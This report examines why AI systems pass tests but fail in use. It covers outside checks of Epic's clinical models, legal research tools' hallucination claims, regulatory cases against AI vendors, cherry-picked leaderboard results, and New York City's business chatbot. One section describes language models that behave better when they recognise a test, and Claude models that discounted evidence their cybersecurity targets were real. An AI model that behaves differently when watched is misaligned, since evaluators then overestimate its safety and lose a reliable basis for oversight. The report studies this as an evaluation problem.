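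In the Princeton tests, most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and format changes, but Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. They did not test reorganised databases, new versions of the software that agents connect to, or documents with a different layout.

Evaluators can get some evidence of how a system handles changes that aren't on the test list by withholding one kind of alteration until the vendor has finished adjusting the system. If the system handles typing errors, which its developers prepared for, but fails on dictated text, which they didn't prepare for, its robustness is probably narrow. Buyers can also restrict a system to the conditions in which it passed testing. A hospital that tested its scan reader on four makes of scanner could send scans from any other make straight to a radiologist.

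## How well do vendors' figures hold up when others measure them?

Outside measurements often fall below the vendor's figure, though some match it and a few are higher. The largest body of evidence concerns Epic Systems, whose electronic health record software has about 41% of the inpatient market. Epic trains prediction models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to its other customers. Many hospitals therefore run the same model on different patients, and researchers can compare the results with the figures in Epic's documentation.

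### Epic's prediction models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The table gives AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Epic's figure | Pooled outside figure | Lowest and highest results |
|---|---|---|---|
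| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) | 0.63 and 0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 0.51 and 0.76 |
| End of life (death within a year) | 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.71 and 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.58 and 0.65 |

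The figures held up for the deterioration model and for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which scored 0.89 in its only outside study, compared with Epic's 0.90. The models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), end of life and missed appointments all fell short by more than a tenth. Guessing would score 0.5, so the sepsis model had only about half of its advertised advantage over guessing.

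The readmission result is less clear. Patel and colleagues write in their abstract that Epic's interval for this model does not overlap with theirs, but both intervals include 0.73. Three of the seven results came from groups that are unusual for a US hospital model: Swiss patients, cancer patients, and people taking intravenous antibiotics at home, the group behind the 0.51 result. The four results from general admissions at US hospitals ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, close to what Epic reported.

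A pooled figure is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Patel and colleagues measured the variation between sites with I², the share of the variation that chance alone would not explain, and it was at least 93% for every pooled model. But very large samples push I² towards 100% even when sites differ only modestly, so the range of results is more informative. Treating the eleven sepsis results as a sample of hospitals gives a rough 95% range of 0.50 to 0.80 for the next hospital to try the model, which runs from no better than chance to close to Epic's figure. The evidence for that range is narrow, because nine of the eleven results came from a single hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan.

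Patel and colleagues suggest that the shortfalls could come from models that fit their training data too closely, different patients, changes over time, and differences in how hospitals set the models up. All of these could occur even if Epic reported its own tests accurately, and none is unique to Epic.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Epic told the researchers in an online meeting that it had measured the model's AUROC at between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites.

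| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

This time the vendor's figure held up well. Three of the four systems met or beat it, and Michigan fell short by 0.01. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%.

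The other rows matter more to a hospital that has to respond to the alerts. Between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because its sepsis rate was less than a third of Oregon's. The cut-off score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied too much for one setting to suit all four hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

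Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, because they are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour, before a blood count was available. The last row of the table counts them as misses. That may be harsh, since doctors had probably begun to suspect infection in many of them, but a hospital told that the sensitivity is 60% would not expect to catch only 42% of its sepsis cases.

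There is also some doubt about the labels. A patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The model's alerts could therefore help create the cases that are then counted as correct predictions. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not rise after the new version went live. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version was already sending alerts and might have had the same effect.

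### Counting patients or counting alerts

The model scores every patient every 15 minutes, so a three-day stay produces 288 scores. An evaluator can test whether the model flagged the patient at any point before sepsis began, or how well each score predicted sepsis in the next few hours. The figures in the table above come from the first, patient-level test, which is the easier one.

In a hypothetical case with two patients, the first triggers 12 alerts but never develops sepsis. The second triggers 16 alerts on her first day and four more in the eight hours before sepsis begins on her third. The model has one false alarm and one success if counted by patient, so its PPV is 50%. But only 4 of the 32 alerts came within eight hours of sepsis, so its PPV counted by alert is 12.5%, which better matches the experience of the nurses who answered them all.

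*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both calculations for 31,951 stays at the three Tufts hospitals in the Boston area. The hospitals ran the revised model without tuning it or showing its alerts to staff, which avoids the problem with the labels.

| | AUROC by patient | AUROC by prediction | PPV by patient | PPV by prediction |
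|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tuned systems, sepsis within 12 hours (Wong and colleagues) | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 13% to 26% | 3% to 5% |
| Tufts, untuned, sepsis within 8 hours (Tuttle and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |

At Tufts, the same model on the same patients either matched Epic's best figure or did only a little better than chance, depending on how its performance was measured. The model raised six false alarms for every correct one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction.

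Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient is biased in the model's favour. The evaluator already knows when sepsis began and selects only the scores from just before it, discarding earlier false alarms in the same patient. Patients without sepsis also go home sooner. Half of them left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

The drop was much larger at Tufts than at the other four systems, and the lack of tuning may not be the only reason. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time, then averaged the results. Wong and colleagues appear to have pooled all the scores. Because high scores and sepsis both cluster in the first hours of a stay, pooling makes the model look more accurate. The right method depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. A hospital that uses an alert to put a patient on a watch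 list once per stay can reasonably count patients, while one that interrupts a nurse with each alert should count alerts.

The two teams also seem to disagree about how to handle false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a time after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC at Tufts fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence the alert that came just before sepsis. That might matter less if the first alert had already made staff more watchful, but a simulation on stored scores can't test this.

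The time window has a similar effect. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the original version in two Houston emergency departments, where the model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Within six hours of the alert, 550 of those patients had developed sepsis, a PPV of 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay the number was 2,253, a PPV of 31.4%. But in half of those 2,253 cases sepsis had begun before the alert, so the higher figure includes many alerts that came too late to predict it.

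### The end-of-life score in cancer patients

*Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, 2025) tested Epic's end-of-life score on outpatients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. Doctors can use the score to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for care. Of the 1,283 patients with a known outcome, 297 died within a year. The score's AUROC was 0.73 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.76).

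The fair comparison is with the 0.86 that Epic reported for cancer patients, not its overall 0.89 to 0.90. Epic had also warned customers that the score might suit cancer patients less well, because hospital records do not reliably include cancer stage in a form the model can read. Even the 0.86 probably came from an easier group, if that group included people with early cancers. Much of a model's AUROC comes from ranking easy pairs correctly, such as a frail 90-year-old and a healthy 30-year-old, and a clinic full of seriously ill patients has few such pairs. The Tufts results show the same effect for sepsis, with a patient-level AUROC of 0.86 overall but 0.75 among people over 69.

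On PPV, Epic's score appeared to do better than promised. Epic had set the high-risk cut-off so that 25% of flagged patients would die within a year, and at Stanford 38% did. That is an effect of the base rate, which was about 1.5% among the patients Epic used and 23% at Stanford. The likelihood ratio removes this effect. It is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of death:

likelihood ratio = [PPV ÷ (1 − PPV)] ÷ [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)]

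Epic's figures imply a ratio of about 22. The ratio was 11.5 in the largest outside study of the score, which followed 215,731 people aged 65 or older, and 2 at Stanford. A flag at Stanford was therefore far less informative than Epic's figures suggest, although it was right more often.

Stanford's own cancer model scored 0.82 on the same patients. Gensheimer helped build that model, and it had the advantage of being trained on Stanford records, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model would work better elsewhere. It does show that a score above 0.73 was possible for these patients.

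### Legal research tools

Companies that sell AI research tools to lawyers have made bold claims about hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. The tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer from them. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed in 2024 that this method cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an early version of the study that tested these claims.

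For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The three tools they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The third tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Still, Stanford HAI, the institute behind the work, called the tools a substantial improvement on GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison.

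Part of the gap comes from different definitions of "hallucination." LexisNexis's claim was about linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that the answer describes wrongly. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts an example in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. A lawyer who relied on that answer would have been wrong in court. The researchers' definition seems closer to what a buyer would take "hallucination-free" to mean.

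LexisNexis replied with a press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), saying that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI, the least accurate of the three. Lexis+ AI's lead over Westlaw's tool was smaller, at 65% to 42%. The finding still counted against the company's own claim, since about a third of Lexis+ AI's answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

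The questions were partly designed to find weaknesses, and some included a false premise to test whether the tool would correct it. The error rates therefore do not measure how often a lawyer would encounter a hallucination in ordinary work.

A newer test gave better results for different products. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing which product had written it. On the questions they answered, the three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. With 200 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. On a broader score that also covered source quality, the products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

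The increase from 65% to 80% between the two studies is weak evidence of progress, because they tested different products and used different questions and grading. The Vals results also include only vendors who were willing to publish them. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor did so after taking the test, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. If vendors with poor scores are the most likely to withdraw, the published average will be higher than the average of everyone tested. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant is its customer.

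### Workado's 98% and where it came from

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of deceptive advertising. The company sold an AI Content Detector for $49 a month, mainly to marketers and other writers, and claimed the tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers would submit. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their own test on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The students had posted all these results online, so Workado's customers could have found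 the lower figures if they had known which model the product used.

The FTC's announcement gave the "accuracy rate" on general text as 53% and described the product as no better than a coin toss. That confuses accuracy with sensitivity. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-written passages, then the model's specificity was about 96%:

(53.2% + 95.8%) ÷ 2 = 74.5%

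This detector would have wrongly flagged about one in 25 human writers, whereas a coin toss would flag half. It still fell far short of 98.3%, and it missed nearly half of the AI-written text. The complaint keeps the two measures separate, though it also compares the detector to a coin toss.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The commission approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and must keep that evidence. It must also send its customers a letter that includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims," as quoted in CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*. The order as first proposed would also require Workado to describe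 its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The same disclosure from other vendors would be useful to buyers.

### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

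The case is weak evidence of how often the software makes mistakes, because the state did not put forward a measured rate of its own. It does show how little such a figure means without a definition. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number written differently. Neither figure covers errors that the company classed as less serious. The advertised rate also has no unit, so it could refer to errors per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 sentences. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At just under one severe error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 summaries would contain one. If the rate was per sentence and a typical summary had 20 sentences, there would be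 about 1,080 severe errors. Either way, Pieces had more than enough output to test its claim, which under the rule of three requires roughly 300,000 cases with no severe errors.

Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its rate, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The company complained that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it says does not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in clinical summaries by severity. That is fair, but the lack of a standard is also a reason to explain the classification to customers. The agreement lasts five years and carries no financial penalty. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either disclose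 what its metrics mean and how it calculates them or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

### Which products and versions the evidence covers

These products are not a random sample, so the evidence cannot show how much vendors overstate their figures on average. Researchers study Epic's models because hundreds of hospitals use them and have the outcome data. Regulators investigate claims that already look doubtful. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools have unusually restrictive terms of use, and outsiders have probably never tested most smaller vendors' products.

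Selective publication may bias the results in either direction. Patel and colleagues suspect that hospitals with disappointing results are less likely to publish them. If so, Epic's models would be even weaker than they appear. But a poor result for a famous product also makes a more interesting paper, especially after the first critical studies of the sepsis model drew so much attention.

Some of the shortfall may come from measuring a different outcome. According to Ostermayer and colleagues, Epic developed the original sepsis model with a definition that used lactic acid levels, while most outside researchers used the newer Sepsis-3 criteria. A model trained to predict one outcome will usually do worse at predicting another. Researchers who cite Sepsis-3 also apply it differently. Wong and colleagues looked for organ failure with a full score that includes laboratory results, while Tuttle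 and colleagues used a shortened one. The difference in definitions partly excuses the vendor, but a hospital that treats patients by the newer criteria still needs to know how well the model predicts sepsis under those criteria.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Nearly all the sepsis studies that Patel and colleagues found concern version 1, and they knew of only one published outside study of version 2. The older results still matter, because in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were using version 1, while 95 had moved to version 2. The legal products have changed more. LLRX cautions that the Stanford study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Vals collected its answers in July 2025, so the version of ChatGPT it tested is well over a year old. Neither study tested the products available to a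 law firm choosing a research tool in December 2026.

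## How can a system pass its tests and still not be ready?

False readiness means that someone has approved a system without strong enough evidence. This can happen without anyone lying. One cause, shown in the hospital studies, is that a system tested on one group of patients may do worse on another. There are at least five other causes, and several can affect the same approval.

### The test measures something else

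Nobody can measure "reasoning", "safety" or "fairness" directly, so benchmark designers choose tasks to stand in for these qualities. Construct validity is the degree to which scores on those tasks are evidence about the qualities themselves.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity), and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded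 the same articles agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias test, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased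 or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a buyer who relies on it may be looking mostly at a reasoning score. However, the comparison did not separate reasoning from general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks, so BBQ accuracy may reflect general ability rather than reasoning specifically.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. They do not treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" can cover several distinct things. Two vendors can therefore both truthfully say they "tested for bias" when they tested for different things.

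Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests asking in such cases what exactly the claim is, what the test covered, and whether the two match. The brief is based on a longer paper by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), *Measurement to Meaning*, which separates what evaluators can measure directly from what they can only infer. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, because that claim goes much further beyond what was tested.

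The paper lists five kinds of validity, which translate into questions for the hospital:

- Content: did the test scans include every kind of emergency the system is supposed to find?
- Criterion: do the system's alerts agree with an established standard, such as the patients' later diagnoses?
- Construct: does the score reflect urgency, or something that often goes with it, such as the use of a portable scanner?
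- External: would the result be similar at another hospital?
- Consequential: what happens to patients once staff start to act on the alerts?

Supporting the claim that the system "flagged 60% of the urgent scans in this set" takes little more than accurate labels, while supporting the claim that it "makes the department safer" takes good answers to all five questions.

### Only the best result is reported

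A vendor who publishes only the best score from several versions of a product inflates it in the same way as an evaluator who picks the best of several prompts. Suppose all the versions have a true accuracy of 90% and the vendor tries each on the same 200 questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The best score will then average about

true accuracy + standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m

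Here m is the average highest value among that many random draws from a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores. Versions that make the same mistakes have a high ρ, so choosing among them gains less.

| Versions tried | m | Best score if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.46 | If ρ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 91.2% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
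| 10 | 1.54 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 94.2% | 93.1% | 91.2% |

Yang and Chen (2026) measured the two higher correlations in a family of closely related models in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*. They got 0.46 when they imagined redrawing individual questions and 0.92 when they imagined redrawing whole subjects, so the size of the inflation would be hard to estimate even with all the data.

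Trying several versions of a system can raise its chance of passing by more than it raises its score. If the buyer requires 93%, a single version with a true accuracy of 90% has a 9% chance of passing. If the vendor tries ten such versions with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 62%.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies could test many private versions there and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To see how much chance affects scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

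LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of those two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it picks the higher score. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, and LMArena points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on it.

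The argument about new votes is good because the votes provide new cases for testing the chosen version, but a vendor with a fixed set of 200 questions doesn't get new cases.

Small leads on leaderboards may mean very little even without selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that in 391 of them the data did not support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better.

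Vendors can also inflate their results in the same way by selecting among customers, time periods or measures. The legal research vendors in the Vals test could also be selective, because they could withdraw before publication.

### The model was tested but the product was not

A model's good test score is weak evidence about the product built around it or how people will use that product. New York City's chatbot for business owners is a well-documented case because both journalists and auditors examined it.

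New York City launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, its portal for public services. The New York City Mayor's Office (2023) announced it together with a plan for responsible AI, which promised a framework for city agencies to carefully evaluate AI tools and their risks. The chatbot used Microsoft's software and an OpenAI model. According to Pattison-Gordon, a journalist who covered the launch, the safety measure the city described was that nobody else could access what users typed. This protects users' privacy but does not make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

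In early 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested New York City's AI chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage and said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online. The city later added warnings, corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take.

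It is still unclear what the city tested before the launch. At a hearing in October 2024, a council member asked an official from the Office of Technology and Innovation, the agency responsible for the chatbot. The official, who did not run the chatbot himself, said he would have to ask his colleagues, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives the fullest answer so far. The agency gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, with too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The test may have been better than the summary suggests, but two years after the launch, the city had not shown its own auditors enough evidence to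 justify launching the chatbot.

The auditors' own trials in 2025 still found faults. When they asked about rubbish disposal for businesses, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. These faults probably come from how the product searches its documents and limits its subjects. If so, a test of the model alone would have missed them. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

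Whether a system is ready also depends on how people respond to it. A shopkeeper who reads advice on the city's official website has good reason to believe it, despite the warning underneath. Staff can also trust a system too much. In the earlier hospital example, staff failed to catch one in five of the collapsed lungs that the scan reader missed, which left 0.5 missed patients a year. If staff start relying on the alerts and fail to catch half, the figure rises to 1.25, even though the system's accuracy has not changed.

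### The model recognises the test

A language model may pick up signs that a situation is artificial, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will be too good. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises, a its failure rate on those, and b its failure rate on cases it takes to be real. Then

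measured failure rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model fails in 1% of the cases it recognises and 10% of the others, and it recognises 80% of the test cases. The measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. The model would pass a test that allows 3%, even though it will fail in 10% of real cases. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely.

If an evaluator knows r, the formula gives an upper limit on b:

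b ≤ measured failure rate ÷ (1 − r)

In this example the limit is 14%, so the real failure rate could be nearly five times the pass mark. The limit also becomes useless as r approaches 1, and r is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. Evaluators can count the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but this gives a minimum at best.

A model can also make the dangerous mistake of treating a real situation as a test. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude models discounted evidence that their targets were real. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on whether it believes a situation is real or staged, so passing obviously staged tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in realistic scenarios.

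Buyers can look for information on test recognition in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. They also have one advantage over the developer, a supply of real cases. If a hospital, for example, runs the system on live scans and records the outputs without acting on them, the inputs contain no signs of a test.

### The organisation wants a pass

The last cause is the way people approve the system. They may treat a completed checklist as a test result, change the standard after seeing the scores, or leave the decision to someone who needs the launch to go ahead. The New York audit contains examples or near-examples of all three.

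At the 2024 hearing, the council member asked whether the official felt comfortable saying that business owners would get accurate answers. The official replied that the people who owned and used the tool had to judge that. He added that the city had followed its AI principles in developing the chatbot. Those principles include being open about a tool's limitations, but a tool can satisfy them and still give wrong answers about the minimum wage.

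The agency changed its measure of accuracy when it defended its figures. It told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week, but it had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions users had asked. When the auditors divided by all questions, they got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The figures for complaints differed even more.

| Measure of negative feedback | Calculation | Result |
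|---|---|---|
| The agency's own weekly reports | 50 of the 70 people who clicked thumbs up or down | 71% |
| The agency's reply to the audit | Negative feedback as a share of all responses | about 2.25% |

The two results appear to be based on the same 50 complaints, since users asked roughly 2,200 questions in those two months. Neither result is an error rate, because people who click are probably unhappier than average, and people who don't click may have believed a wrong answer.

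A dispute over loading times is less clear-cut. City policy requires pages to respond in under three seconds on average, and the agency's own test found that the button for opening the chatbot took more than 24. In its reply, printed with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the agency argued that the policy already allowed 30 seconds for complex pages such as this one. The auditors answered that opening a chatbot is a simple action. So the agency may not have moved the threshold. But a policy with two limits, and no record of which one applies to which page, lets an organisation choose between them after it has seen the result. The policy also has the agency's quality director and the project managers approve these performance tests, so some of the approvers are also responsible for delivering the project.

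All this comes from one agency, which rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations and accused the auditors of lacking technical expertise. Such anecdotes show how an organisation can convince itself that a system has passed, but not how often that happens.

### When an imperfect test is good enough

An obvious reply is that all tests are imperfect but still catch many faults, and that people go without a useful system while they wait for a better test. Salaudeen and colleagues make part of this argument. A test that does not establish a broad claim may still support a narrower one, and throwing that evidence away would be wasteful.

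Alaska's court system built a chatbot called AVA to help people with probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's estate. Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) describes how the team asked AVA 91 questions and checked each answer. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, this small test was enough to expose hallucinations. In a news report held by the AI Incident Database, a team member said the hallucinations occurred "regardless of the model", even though the chatbot was supposed to use only its own knowledge base. The court found these faults before the public could rely on the answers.

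Finding and fixing the system's problems took time. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* reports that a project planned for three months took more than a year. The court also gave up part of its original aim of matching what its human staff tell people. Narrowing the intended use after a disappointing test is legitimate because it limits the claim to what the evidence supports. It would not have been legitimate to keep the original claim and lower the pass mark.

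AVA's later results call for some caution, though. The developers improved its answers between rounds of testing and then kept 15 of the questions for continued checks. Those questions help detect when an update breaks something, but they provide little evidence of how AVA would handle new ones. Even a perfect score on 15 fresh, randomly chosen questions would be compatible with an error rate of 18%.

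More testing is worth the delay when

chance of finding a serious fault × harm the fault would do before anyone noticed > benefit lost by waiting

The case for launching early is strongest when mistakes are easy to see and undo, somebody checks the output, and the alternative is poor. A scan reader that only adds a second opinion may meet these conditions after a modest test if radiologists still read every scan promptly. It would not meet them if radiologists left the scans it didn't flag until after the weekend.

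New York's chatbot did badly on nearly every count. Business owners asked it questions because they did not know the rules, so they would have had trouble spotting a wrong answer, and following one could mean breaking the law. They would have lost little by waiting, because the chatbot drew at first on material already on the city's business website. The city called the chatbot a beta test throughout, but told the auditors it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. A trial with no end date and no standard for success can go on indefinitely without producing a decision, and this one lasted almost two years after the press reported the errors.

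### Signs in a test report

Many of the signs are omissions from the report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on how to evaluate AI, found agreement that reporting is a weak point in the field. The vendor may have done the work and failed to describe it, so a gap is a reason to ask rather than proof of a fault.

| Cause of false readiness | Signs in the report |
|---|---|
| The test measures something else | A broad word such as "safe" or "unbiased" rests on a single benchmark, with no definition and no sample questions |
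| Only the best result is reported | There is one score and no count of the versions, runs or measures tried, and nobody retested the chosen version on fresh cases |
| The product was not tested | The results are for a named model, and the report does not describe the instructions, documents, tools or users |
| The model recognises the test | All the safety results come from staged scenarios, or the most realistic scenarios have the worst results |
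| The organisation wants a pass | The pass mark has no date or is later than the scores, denominators differ between documents, or the person who approved the system is also responsible for launching it |

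## What testing do the rules require, and how much is done?

The major American and European rules on AI testing rarely require buyers to test a system on their own cases before using it. US federal agencies are the main exception. For most other buyers, the rules apply to the vendor instead, have not taken effect, or are only advice.

Some rules require someone to run a test, some require the vendor to show its test results, and a few require evidence that the system works in the buyer's own setting.

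| Rule | Testing | Proof of testing for the buyer | Proof on the buyer's own use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required of the vendor | Declared accuracy and how the vendor measured it | Not required | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US memoranda for federal agencies | Required for high-impact uses | Detailed results, if the vendor runs the test | Required in part, with the agency's own data | In force, with waivers |
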